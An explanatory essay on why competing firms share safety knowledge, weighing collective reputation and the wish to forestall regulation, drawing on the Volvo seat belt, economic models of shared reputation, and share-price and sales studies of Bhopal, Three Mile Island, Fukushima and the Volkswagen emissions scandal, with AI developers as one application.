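# Why rival firms share safety knowledge: collective reputation and the wish to hold off regulation

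## What needs explaining when a firm gives safety knowledge to a rival?

Firms that compete for the same customers sometimes share safety knowledge, meaning the techniques, test methods, incident reports and threat warnings that help a firm avoid causing harm. Airlines, chemical makers and nuclear plant operators have done this for decades, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of it too. The practice seems odd because a firm that keeps its safety knowledge to itself may be able to sell a safer product than its rivals. Yet firms have two self-interested reasons to share. One firm's disaster can damage the whole industry's reputation, and firms that visibly cooperate on safety may persuade a government to delay or soften binding rules.

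### The Volvo seat belt

The most famous gift of this kind is the three-point seat belt, which the Swedish carmaker Volvo let any other carmaker use without paying. Nils Bohlin, an engineer Volvo had hired from the aircraft industry, designed a belt with one strap across the chest and another across the hips, meeting at a low anchor beside the seat. His Swedish patent application dates from 29 August 1958, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article from the German patent office (DPMA). A dealer in Kristianstad received the first car with the belt as standard on 13 August 1959, according to Volvo (2009).

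The date of the gift is less certain. According to a January 2009 release in Volvo Cars' *Press & Media* section, the company opened the patent "immediately". A later Volvo Cars release, *Volvo For Life Fund launches*, says that the company introduced the belt in 1959 and "later" granted free use. Lemelson-MIT's short biography of the inventor, *Nils Bohlin*, seems to date the decision to about 1963. The difference matters because a firm that shares a design after four years of exclusive use gives up much less than one that shares it on the first day.

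Some of what people repeat about the gift is wrong. Iowa DOT (2024), the transport department of a US state, says Volvo never patented the belt, but the US patent dates from July 1962. The best-known statement of Volvo's reasons, that the belt had more value as a free life-saving tool than as a source of profit, dates from no earlier than 2013. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced the wording to a retrospective on a British motoring website. Volvo Cars said in 2019 that the reason was to improve traffic safety, but it was writing sixty years after the event and for publicity. Its anniversary releases explain why Volvo developed a better belt: a relative of Gunnar Engellau, then Volvo's president, had died in a road accident partly because of the failings of the older two-point belt. But they quote no document from 1959 on why Volvo gave the new belt away.

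The patent may also have been worth less than the usual story suggests. Vattenfall, Sweden's state power utility, says Volvo's 1959 belt was based on its own research into staff safety. Travel accidents among its employees rose sharply between 1953 and 1954, and it asked the carmakers who supplied it to fit belts. They showed little interest, arguing that a belt would make motorists think car travel was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then developed a diagonal belt, partly by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane, and Vattenfall's medical adviser took the idea to Engellau. Andreasson and Baeckstroem (2000), in *The Seat Belt*, a history that Vattenfall published, add that the utility ended its project in 1959 and left the industry to carry on. Vattenfall has an interest in claiming credit, but Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* also says that Bohlin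 perfected a prototype that somebody had presented to the company. The Swedish patent office also hesitated over whether the belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*.

Volvo may also have had a commercial reason to share its seat belt design, though this is only an inference. If buyers take a seat belt as a sign that a car is dangerous, the only firm that fits belts is at a disadvantage, which disappears once every firm fits them. Volvo's customers did at first resist the new belt, so the company had some reason to want its rivals to fit it too.

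### Why sharing is a puzzle

Safety knowledge costs money to produce. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists an AI company's costs as testing, data collection, research into social effects, and delay, which may give a competitor the advantage of being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were then at OpenAI, which faced these costs itself. Copying safety knowledge is cheap, since a rival can take a seat belt apart in an afternoon. Askell and colleagues note that a firm that enters a market late can free-ride on the leader's research, meaning it benefits without contributing to the cost.

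A firm that makes its rivals safer also loses a competitive advantage, because buyers who prefer safe products and can identify them will pay less for the others. The size of that loss depends on how well buyers can judge safety. Askell and colleagues argue that people who use AI systems will mostly be unable to judge how safe they are, much as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Buyers who cannot judge safety will not pay extra for it, so a firm loses fewer sales by sharing. But the firm also has less reason to do safety work in the first place, so firms that lose little by sharing may also have little to share.

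What exactly a firm gives up varies with the kind of knowledge, and there are four kinds worth keeping apart.

Techniques are designs and methods that make a product safer, such as Bohlin's seat belt. A firm that shares a technique gives up a head start, and sometimes the advantage of a better product, because many techniques improve more than safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made models more helpful to users, so a company that publishes similar work may help its competitors commercially.

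Test methods are ways to find out whether a product is safe. Volvo ran sled tests and crash tests on the available kinds of seat belt before it launched its own in the United States in 1963. A firm that shares a test method loses few sales directly, because the rival still has to build a product that passes. The risk is that the rival or a journalist will run the test on the firm's own product and publish the score.

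Incident reports describe harm that happened, and near-miss reports describe harm that almost did. Sharing either can embarrass a firm and expose it to legal claims. Near misses are especially awkward to report, because outsiders would usually never have learned of them. In 1967, for example, Volvo shared incident data on 28,000 accidents, drawn from every collision in Sweden that involved one of its cars over a year. Those data were less awkward to share because they showed that the company's seat belt worked.

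A firm sends a threat warning when somebody is attacking or misusing a product, or has found a way to. AI companies need such warnings, though carmakers in 1959 had little use for them. The firm that sends one admits that it was a target and perhaps that the attack succeeded, and it spares its competitor the same trouble. The warning could also leak, and other attackers could learn the method from it. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that some research into making AI systems robust against attack is safer unpublished. This is a reason not to tell the public, but a much weaker reason not to tell a competitor in confidence, so a firm's publications are a poor guide to what it shares.

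### Two motives, and several others

Outsiders often judge an industry as a group. Their opinion of the group is its collective reputation, and it affects each firm whatever the firm's own record. If one firm fails badly, customers, investors and officials may think worse of the others too. Because of this spillover harm, a firm may find it worthwhile to help a rival avoid a disaster. But a firm can also gain from a rival's failure, since some of the customers who leave the rival will come to it. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for rival developers to cooperate on safety: they trust one another, all gain a lot if all cooperate, a firm loses little if it cooperates alone, a firm gains little by cheating, and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. A shared reputation adds to the losses when nobody cooperates, but it doesn't make rivals trust one another.

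A firm's own reputation for safety is different from its industry's collective reputation, though the two are easily confused. Delaney and colleagues expect a company with a good name for safety to attract better staff and more customers. This gives a firm a reason to be safe and to be seen as safe, but by itself it is no reason to help a rival become safer, and it may be a reason to keep the rival behind.

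Firms may also share safety knowledge to forestall regulation, which means preventing binding rules, delaying them or making them milder. Legislators have less reason to impose rules on an industry that seems to be policing itself, and a joint safety programme is visible evidence of this. Regulation threatens the whole industry because a law passed after one firm's accident binds the careful firms as well as the careless one. Askell and colleagues list burdensome regulation of the industry among the negative consequences of releasing unsafe products.

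Writers on business often call forestalling regulation "regulatory preemption", which is easily confused with federal preemption, where a national law overrides state laws. Federal preemption can itself bring new regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that in September 2026 US Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, oblige developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A company that lobbies for either bill is asking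 for binding rules, but it might still be forestalling regulation if it expects the federal rules to be milder than the state rules they displace. If it lobbied for a federal override with no federal duties attached, it would only be forestalling regulation. Support for federal preemption therefore reveals little about a company's motive until one compares the federal rules with the state rules they would displace.

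Firms may also share safety knowledge for reasons unrelated to reputation or the threat of regulation. Rivals may split the cost of research that they all need but can't sell. They may trade knowledge, each sharing because the other does so in return. Liability can encourage sharing, since a firm will find a practice easier to defend in court if its whole industry follows it, but fear of lawsuits is also a reason to keep incident reports private. Publishing good safety work may help a company recruit researchers, who like to work with people whose research they admire. A firm may also give away a design so that it becomes the standard and the firm doesn't have to adapt to someone else's later.

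Finally, the people who run a firm may believe that sharing is right. Askell and colleagues treat companies as profit-seekers for most of their analysis, as a worst case, though they say they do not find this plausible. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks helped to motivate the founding of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They still leave values out of their analysis, partly because companies may grow more profit-driven as the money at stake grows. That seems a fair reason not to rely on conviction, but conviction may still explain some of the sharing.

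### How to tell the motives apart

Firms' stated reasons for sharing are weak evidence of their motives, since a firm with any of these motives has reason to say it shares to save lives. Better evidence comes from when firms share, who receives the knowledge, and whether anyone is watching. The predictions below follow from the logic of each motive.

| Reason for sharing | When sharing should rise | Who should receive the knowledge |
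|---|---|---|
| Protecting collective reputation | After a rival's failure | The weakest firms above all, in private if need be |
| Forestalling regulation | When a law is close, falling off once the threat fades | Any firm, provided legislators can see it |
| Splitting research costs | When an expensive common problem appears | Firms of similar ability that can pay their part |
| Reciprocal exchange | Steadily, until one side stops giving | Firms with something to give back |
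| Limiting liability | After lawsuits or court rulings | The whole industry, on the record |
| Recruiting researchers | When talent is scarce | The public, under the researchers' names |
| Setting the standard | Before rivals settle on another design | Every firm that might adopt the design |
| Conviction | Whenever the knowledge would prevent harm | Whoever can use it, seen or unseen |

The reputation and cost-sharing motives differ most in how they would lead companies to treat the least careful firm, when that firm's conduct sets the whole group's reputation. Companies that want to protect the group's reputation should put the most effort into helping that firm, even though it has nothing to offer in return, while companies that want to divide research costs should leave it out and work with their equals. If the leading firms exchange methods among themselves and ignore the laggards, the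 reputation motive probably explains little of the sharing.

What a firm shares also helps identify its motive. A firm worried about another accident should share whatever makes one less likely, including unflattering incident reports. A firm worried about new legislation should prefer reassuring measures, such as joint principles and new institutes, and should be wary of circulating a list of near misses that might come up in a legislative hearing.

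The wish to protect reputation and the wish to hold off regulation are hardest to tell apart after a disaster. Reputations fall and legislators start drafting in the same few weeks, so either motive could explain a burst of sharing. Separating them requires cases where only one pressure was present, such as a bill introduced without an accident or an accident in a country whose government had no intention of acting. Conviction is even harder to separate from concern for reputation, because both are reasons to help the weakest firm. But if a rival's failure would not damage the sharer's reputation, a firm acting on conviction should still have a reason to help, while a firm that cares only about its reputation should not.

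Volvo is a poor example of a firm sharing safety knowledge to protect its industry's reputation or hold off regulation. Its own accounts of the gift don't link it to a rival's disaster or a pending law. Lemelson-MIT credits Volvo's 1967 accident report with helping to inspire the US requirement that carmakers fit three-point belts in front seats, and a company trying to hold off regulation would be unlikely to publish such strong evidence for it. But every Volvo had carried the belt in front since 1963, so the rule cost Volvo very little and its competitors rather more. Volvo may have wanted to set the industry standard, or it may have acted from conviction. Evidence for the reputation and regulation motives has to come from industries where one firm's accident frightened other firms' customers, or legislators who could regulate them all.

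## How can one firm's failure harm rivals that did nothing wrong?

A firm can suffer for a rival's failure because outsiders don't know which firm did what, because they take the failure as evidence about a technology that every firm uses, or because governments or boycotters penalise the whole industry. Economists developed most of the theory for apples, wine and cheating officials, and only part of it applies to disasters.

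### When outsiders cannot tell who did what

The economist Jean Tirole built the first formal model of a group's reputation in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). He treats it as an aggregate of the members' own reputations, which outsiders see only imperfectly. Collective reputation matters when outsiders can see some but not all of a member's record, because they fill the gaps with what they know about the other members. Members would have no reason to behave well if their records were completely hidden, and outsiders would have no use for the group's reputation if they could see each member's full record.

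In the working-paper version, Tirole (1993) uses corruption as the main example. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they gain by it. A buyer who trusts a supplier gives it the valuable work, while a wary buyer gives it a lesser job in which cheating does less damage. Buyers don't always discover past cheating. Either of two outcomes can then persist among the same people. In one, opportunists behave, so buyers trust any supplier not known to have cheated, which makes a clean record worth keeping. In the other, opportunists cheat and buyers distrust even suppliers with clean records, which leaves opportunists no reason to stop.

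To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that of every 100 suppliers, 30 never cheat, 20 always cheat and 50 are opportunists, and that half of those who cheat still look clean. When the opportunists behave, 90 suppliers look clean and 80 of them (89%) are honest. When the opportunists cheat, 65 look clean and only 30 of them (46%) are honest, so an honest supplier with a clean record loses about half its credibility because of what other suppliers did.

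Tirole then asks what happens if cheating becomes so profitable for a single period that everybody does it. Those who cheated now have bad records and little to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers distrust them too because they can't distinguish them from older members whose cheating went unnoticed. If the suspicion lasts long enough, honesty becomes unprofitable for newcomers as well, so they cheat, and the next cohort faces the same suspicion. The group can stay corrupt long after the original culprits have gone, and a one-period crackdown doesn't end the corruption. However, Tirole's 1996 article also includes conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

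The group members in Tirole's theory are individuals, such as officials or a firm's employees. Management researchers later applied the theory to firms within an industry, where it fits less well. Firms in hazardous industries are often few, old and well known, so the public will seldom mistake a new firm for an old offender.

Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, compare a reputation shared by firms to a fishery. Buyers discover a product's quality only by using it and can't trace it to its producer, so the price depends on the industry's reputation, which drifts towards the average quality of what all the firms sell. A firm that sells poor goods at the price its rivals' good work has earned depletes the reputation they all share. If one of N firms improves its quality, the average rises by only 1/N of that improvement, but the firm pays the whole cost.

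In the model's equilibrium, each firm stops improving quality once the extra revenue from a better reputation, per pound of extra cost, falls to 1 + rN/s. N is the number of firms, r is the rate at which they discount future income, and s is the speed at which buyers learn about quality. With illustrative values of 5% for r and 0.5 a year for s, a lone firm makes every improvement that would return at least £1.10 per pound. Ten firms skip any improvement that would return less than £2 per pound to each of them if they all made it, and a hundred firms skip anything below £11. The formula also assumes that each firm expects its rivals to adjust their quality as the reputation changes. A firm that expects them to keep quality high regardless is much more tempted to cheat, and with ten firms the threshold rises from £2 to £11.

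Winfree and McCluskey apply the model to apples from Washington State. The grading system there rewarded growers for colour, shape and size but not taste, and a shopper disappointed by one apple may buy fewer apples or switch to another fruit. Low prices and flat consumption are consistent with this account, but also with a glut. In the model, a minimum quality standard would make every grower better off. Growers could also threaten to lower their own quality if anyone cheats, but the threat may not be credible because the lasting damage to their shared reputation would hurt them too. Such a threat makes no sense for safety, because carrying it out would mean deliberately risking disasters. Better labelling also helps. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, find that quality and profits rise even if buyers learn only which country a product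 came from.

### Can a shared reputation make firms more careful?

Several economists have found that pooling reputations can improve conduct. In *The Economics of Collective Brands*, Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) argue that a small producer gains little from a good record because it has too few customers to spread much news of its quality. If several small producers sell under one name, buyers learn more about the name than they would about any one firm, so each member has a reputation worth protecting. This benefit outweighs free-riding only if the group isn't too large and investment makes a big difference to quality.

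Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, find a different advantage of sharing a reputation. Their earlier working paper (2017) illustrates it with a limousine company that has two drivers and can either publish their names beside customers' reviews or withhold them. A named driver with excellent reviews can make less effort for a while, because one more good ride adds little to a reputation that is already high. If the company withholds the names, neither driver's reputation gets so good that effort is no longer worthwhile. In the long run, though, each driver is tempted to rely on the other's efforts.

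Which effect is stronger depends on what buyers can learn from a good or bad result. Where good work proves competence, as with expensive watches, pooling reputations helps if buyers already think most firms are competent. Where bad work proves incompetence, as with mass-produced goods, pooling helps if buyers think most firms are incompetent. Safety looks more like the second case, because a disaster can expose a badly run firm, while a year without accidents proves little. If so, pooling would encourage care mainly in industries the public already distrusts.

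Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, make a similar distinction between settings where only good news comes out, such as wine reviews, and settings where only bad news does, such as scandals. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering good quality in the first setting or bad quality in the second, and measure both reputation and the cost of good quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If only good news comes out, a fall in reputation from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the highest cost a producer will accept for good quality from 0.05 to 0.40, because the producer has more to gain from recognition. Pooling can therefore help in this setting, since free-riders lower the group's reputation and the more efficient producers respond by trying harder. If only bad news comes out, the same fall in reputation lowers the highest acceptable cost from 0.45 to 0.10, because the producer has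 less to lose.

Industrial accidents are bad news, so the most encouraging of these results probably don't apply to them. Fishman and colleagues also hold market shares fixed, and Fleckinger and colleagues assume that producers don't compete for customers, so we can't tell from either model whether a firm would profit from a rival's disgrace.

### When everyone knows who failed

A major accident may harm a firm's rivals even though the public usually knows which firm was responsible. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett explained this in 2002 with the idea of a "reputation commons". In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King write that such a commons arises as soon as one firm's actions affect how people judge another. The firms then share a reputation as herders share a pasture, though the danger is damage rather than overuse. Barnett and King give the example of contaminated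 spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms where no contamination was found.

Firms may also share penalties even if nobody thinks worse of them. US water pollution rules often set one guideline for a whole industry, partly because a common policy is easier to administer. When the US government couldn't establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Barnett and King note that activists singled out Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, although conditions were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers and sometimes better. All firms in those industries therefore risked being targeted.

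The models of Tirole and of Winfree and McCluskey treat a group's reputation as an average of its members' conduct, which probably understates the influence of the worst firm. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, cite psychological research showing that people give striking events too much weight when judging a group. One catastrophe may then count for more than decades of uneventful operation at other firms. In the extreme case, the least careful firm, or weak link, sets the whole group's reputation. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014) explores this with a model and the case of European chlorine companies, which acted together to restore their reputation after critics called them unsafe.

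However, people can think worse of an innocent firm without being biased or confused. Suppose the public sees a 20% chance that a technology is inherently dangerous, so that each firm using it has a 10% risk of disaster every year, and an 80% chance that it is sound, with a yearly risk of 1%. The estimated yearly risk at any one firm is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. Then one firm has a disaster. The possibility that the technology is dangerous accounted for 2.0 of those 2.8 percentage points, so its probability rises to 2.0/2.8, or about 71%. The estimated risk at a rival with a perfect record rises to 0.71 × 10% + 0.29 × 1%, or about 7.4%.

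Now suppose that the public trusts the technology but thinks each firm has a 20% chance of being dangerous for reasons of its own, such as bad management. The failed firm's estimated risk still rises to 7.4%, but the rival's stays at 2.8% because a disaster at one firm is no evidence about another. If the public thinks the shared technology and firm-specific problems are equally likely explanations, the rival's estimated risk is halfway between 2.8% and 7.4%.

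| What the public believes about causes | Estimated yearly risk at the failed firm | Estimated yearly risk at an innocent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before any disaster | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All firms share the cause | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Shared and firm-specific causes are equally likely | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| The cause is specific to each firm | 7.4% | 2.8% |

Customers choosing between firms care how much more dangerous the failed firm looks than its rivals. Anyone deciding whether to use the technology at all cares how much more dangerous the rivals look than they did before the failure. If the cause is common to all the firms, customers have no reason to switch, since a rival looks just as dangerous. The failed firm therefore has an interest in blaming the technology, while its rivals would rather blame the firm.

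Barnett and King expect a major crisis to make an industry more vulnerable to later failures, because people interpret small events in light of the crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, minor airline security breaches that would once have gone unnoticed drew press coverage and calls for stricter rules. In the example, a second disaster, at another firm, raises a rival's estimated risk more than the first only if people trusted the technology to begin with. If they start with a 1% suspicion, the first disaster adds 0.7 percentage points and the second adds 3.7. If they start at 20%, the first adds 4.6 points and the second only 2.2, because suspicion is already high by then.

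An industry can recover by the same arithmetic. Each year that one firm operates without a disaster lowers the suspicion slightly, and about 24 such firm-years bring it from 71% back to 20%. Ten firms would need less than two and a half years, provided that people notice the safe years. Tirole's groups recover much less easily because distrust changes how their members behave, whereas here it doesn't change how safe the technology is.

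Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, ask how firms respond when every accident costs every firm in the industry. Each of several identical firms can pay to eliminate its own accident risk. Each further accident adds more to the shared loss than the one before. If this loss is large compared with the cost of precaution minus the damages a firm would otherwise expect to pay, every firm takes precautions. If it is small, none does, and in between only some do. Because a firm counts only its own part of the loss, it may skip a precaution that would be well worth the money to the industry as a whole.

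In Baniak and Grajzl's model, careless rivals make a firm more careful, since one more accident on top of several would be especially damaging. That contradicts Tirole's account, in which a bad group reputation removes a firm's reason to behave well. The two accounts differ because they rest on different assumptions about reputation that is already damaged. Losses may well accelerate after the first few accidents, but not forever, because a firm can't lose more than it has. Baniak and Grajzl's assumption seems better suited to an industry that still has public trust to lose, and Tirole's to one that has lost most of it.

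### Spillover harm against customer gain

One firm's failure also sends customers looking for another supplier. Suppose five firms have 100 customers each. One has a disaster and loses 40 customers, of whom 30 move to the other four firms and 10 stop buying the product. Each rival gains 7.5 customers. A rival comes out 2.5 ahead if the disaster scares away 5 of its own customers, but 2.5 behind if it scares away 10.

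Other things equal, a firm also has more to fear from a rival's disaster when it has many competitors than when it has only one or two. The customers who leave the failed firm are divided among more rivals, but the scare still affects all of each rival's own customers. With 20 rivals instead of four, each would gain only 1.5 customers, and losing 2 of its own would leave it worse off.

American brewing experienced both effects, though the cause was legislation rather than an accident. Yue and Ingram report research by Wade, Swaminathan and Saxon (1998) on state laws that banned alcohol. When one state passed a ban, the number of breweries in neighbouring states rose. But when too many neighbouring states had bans, the number of local breweries fell, because brewing itself was losing public acceptance.

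When a firm fails, similar rivals can gain its customers but also suffer from the damage to its reputation. Yue and Ingram point out that firms with similar resources, technologies and practices are the most likely to share a reputation, and are also each other's closest competitors. Evans and Guinnane, in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, likewise conclude that a regulator can create a common reputation only among groups of producers that are not too different. Rivals gain more if they sell the same product, because customers can switch easily, but suffer more if they use the same production method, because one firm's accident is then evidence about the others. For example, a gas-fired power station sells the same electricity as a nuclear one, so it could take over a failed reactor's customers without inheriting the fear of reactors.

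Buyers who can tell firms apart are more likely to reward the careful ones. Yue and Ingram say that a firm that fully distinguishes itself from its industry has no reputation commons to worry about. Few firms have the resources to do this, however, and activists sometimes even target responsible firms because those firms are more likely to give in.

How many customers rivals gain from a firm's failure depends on whether buyers can do without the industry's product. Apple buyers can switch to pears, but when customers need a product that has no substitute, most of those who leave the failed firm will go to its rivals. Baniak and Grajzl, drawing on King, Lenox and Barnett, add that concentrated industries may be able to use their market power to withstand a boycott, and that firms far from the final consumer are less exposed to boycotts because they are less visible.

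But communities and workers, like customers, can turn against an industry. Communities may refuse to have its plants nearby, and workers may not want its jobs. A firm could win a failed rival's customers and then be unable to get the sites or staff it needs to serve them.

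## How large has the harm to rivals been?

Rivals' measured losses range from a fraction of 1% of their share value after an ordinary chemical accident to almost a quarter of their US sales after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some airlines seem to have gained from a competitor's crash. Most of the studies use share prices, which react within days but combine everything investors expect to follow from a disaster, including new laws. A few use sales, which show more directly what customers did.

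### How an event study works

An event study measures how much news changed the value of a firm's shares. A share price reflects the profits investors expect. If they think one firm's accident will drive customers away from the whole industry, or lead to expensive rules, its rivals' shares should fall as soon as the news is out. But share prices move every day for other reasons, so the researcher first has to estimate how each share price would have moved without the accident.

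In their study of US chemical firms, Barnett and King used the standard equation for this:

expected return = a + b × market return

A return is the percentage change in value over a day. The number b, usually called beta, measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and a is its average daily drift. Barnett and King estimated both from the 254 trading days before each accident. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Barnett and King used five days.

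Suppose a share has a beta of 0.8 and no drift, and the market falls by 1% on the day of a rival's accident. The share's expected return is −0.8%. If it falls by 2%, its abnormal return is −1.2%, a loss of £120 million for a firm worth £10 billion.

The method works best for a sudden event and a window of a few days, because over months ordinary price movements can outweigh the effect of the accident. Even in a short window, other bad news for the industry can look like spillover from the accident. A larger sample of firms doesn't solve this, since the same news affects all of them. The method also measures only the net effect on a rival. If a rival's shares don't move, investors may expect no effect, or they may expect the rival to gain enough customers to offset the damage.

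### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that the shares of 47 other US chemical firms fell after the disaster. Firms that had written more about the environment in their earlier annual reports lost less, perhaps because investors thought they were better prepared for new rules.

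Barnett and King studied ordinary accidents before and after Bhopal, which they left out of their sample because it was so extreme. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and found 359 possible accidents. They kept the 92 that had injured or killed someone, that they could date and trace to a firm, and that didn't coincide with other company news. They then measured the abnormal returns of other firms with chemical operations, drawing on 735 firms in all.

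The firm that had the accident lost about 1% of its share value on average. Other firms with a plant in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15% if the accident injured 3 or 4 employees, which was typical, and a further 0.83% if an employee died.

These averages combine periods with very different losses. A typical accident cost the other firms about 0.3% before Bhopal and 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of 1989. From 1990, when the industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, was under way, the loss was negligible. It fell because accidents at firms in the programme now did less harm to all other firms. Members were no better protected than non-members against accidents elsewhere. Barnett and King suspect that the programme worked by improving communication with the public, since earlier studies had found that members didn't cut pollution any faster than other firms.

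The evidence for the rise in harm to rivals after Bhopal is thinner than the sample size suggests, because only 4% of the observations, equivalent to about four of the 92 accidents, come from before the disaster. More data support the later fall, but other changes around 1990 could also explain it. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the fall by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and found no significant effect. They don't claim that losses this small drove the industry to act, and think firms were more worried about another very large accident.

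Product recalls have hurt rivals too. Barnett and King cite Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), who found that one drug company's recall reduced the value of a group of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Mitchell (1989) estimated that makers of non-prescription medicines lost $4.06 billion after somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, although no manufacturer was to blame.

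### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Most American utilities were then local monopolies, so a household that distrusted its supplier couldn't switch to another. Other utilities therefore gained no customers to offset the harm they suffered from the accident.

Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, studied the share prices of 83 US utilities. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*, reports their finding that the utilities had lost 4% on average after five weeks, and that those with at least 20% of their capacity in nuclear power had lost 6.6%. Utilities whose reactors came from Babcock & Wilcox, which built the failed reactor, had lost 6.9%. The small gap between the last two figures suggests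 that investors had turned against nuclear power in general more than against one manufacturer's reactors. Hill and Schneeweis (1983) studied 64 utilities, 34 of them with nuclear plants, and also found the largest losses among the firms most reliant on nuclear power.

The accident may also have made utility shares riskier to hold. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* (Ferstl, 2012) reports that Bowen and colleagues found a lasting rise in risk. Aktar cites a bond-market study by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in which lenders demanded a higher risk premium from every electric utility, but a much higher one from those with reactors.

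By contrast, Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, found no lasting loss either for 17 utilities that ran their own reactors or for 28 that had none. Their data ran from 60 weeks before the accident to 60 weeks after it. They object that an ordinary event study assumes a constant beta, the measure of how a share moves with the market, and will give misleading results if the accident changed it. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1986) makes a similar criticism of Bowen and colleagues.

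Chen and colleagues' objection is reasonable, but their test was too weak to settle the matter. After making the adjustments they recommend, they found no significant loss even at General Public Utilities, which owned the failed reactor. That company had cut its dividend and warned of bankruptcy, and its unadjusted abnormal returns added up to −87% by the end of the period. The weekly price movements they report also imply that the cumulative return of their nuclear group would typically differ from zero by about 15 percentage points over 60 weeks by chance, so they could easily have missed a loss of 6.6%.

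The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is another test, because the Soviet plant didn't compete with American utilities and its design differed from that of almost all American reactors. Aktar examined the share prices of 99 US utilities over the three trading days from 28 April. Prices fell further for utilities that had more nuclear capacity and were already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and for those with reactors close to cities. However, an earlier study by Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993) found the largest losses among utilities with only a little nuclear capacity, which Aktar considers an anomaly.

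### Did investors fear the public or the regulator?

A nuclear utility's share price might fall after an accident because the public now fears reactors, or because investors expect officials to make reactors more expensive to run. After Three Mile Island, both happened at once. Bowen and colleagues describe growing public concern alongside tighter safety rules, delayed certificates for new plants and cancelled projects. The two causes are hard to separate even in principle when the utility is a local monopoly, because customers who can't leave can hurt it mainly by putting pressure on its regulators. Aktar's finding about utilities already in trouble with the Commission suggests that expected regulation was at least part of the reason share prices fell.

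The chemical results have the same problem. In 1990 Congress passed a major clean air law that included new duties to prevent chemical accidents. Investors may have reacted less to later accidents because the rules they had feared were already in force, rather than because the public trusted the industry more. Barnett and King also quote a broker who said that after Bhopal insurers became reluctant to cover any business associated with chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public. An event study would count the resulting losses as spillover harm too, even though they came from insurers rather than from customers or legislators.

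A policy announcement made on a different day from the accident can help separate the causes of rivals' losses. Schug used this approach to study German nuclear companies after the March 2011 disaster in *The financial impact of the Fukushima reactor meltdown on the stock returns*. Shareholders of three companies lost €6.94 billion in total, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's announcement of a new nuclear policy had a significant negative effect of its own. But this is a student thesis about only three firms, and Merkel's government began to change its policy within three days of the disaster, so the first losses may also reflect expected regulation.

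A fall in rivals' share prices is therefore consistent with either motive for sharing safety knowledge. Sales figures are more useful for telling the two apart, because car buyers are unlikely to think about a manufacturer's future regulatory costs.

### The Volkswagen emissions scandal

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that made them appear to meet emissions limits during official tests. Volkswagen admitted the deception two days later. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) examines how the scandal affected US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makes outside the Volkswagen group. German carmakers had encouraged Americans to think of them together by advertising "German engineering", and Volkswagen claimed in a 2014 commercial that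 everyone knew the world's best cars came from Germany.

Bachmann and colleagues first compared sales growth at the three German makes with growth at non-German makes. The two groups grew at similar rates before the scandal, but afterwards growth at the German makes fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. Leaving out diesel cars reduced the gap only to 8.4 points, so a general retreat from diesel can't be the main explanation.

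That comparison understates the reputational damage if some buyers who gave up on Volkswagen chose a BMW instead. To separate the two effects, Bachmann and colleagues needed to know which cars buyers see as alternatives, so they used a survey in which households named the car they had bought and the one they had most seriously considered instead. They combined this with sales, prices and features to estimate how much buyers valued each kind of car in 2010–14 and in 2016. The average buyer's valuation of a Volkswagen group car fell by $3,057. For the other German makes, which weren't implicated, it fell by $2,057, about two-thirds as much.

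They then used the US car market of 2014, before the scandal, to simulate the other German makes' sales with and without each change in buyers' tastes.

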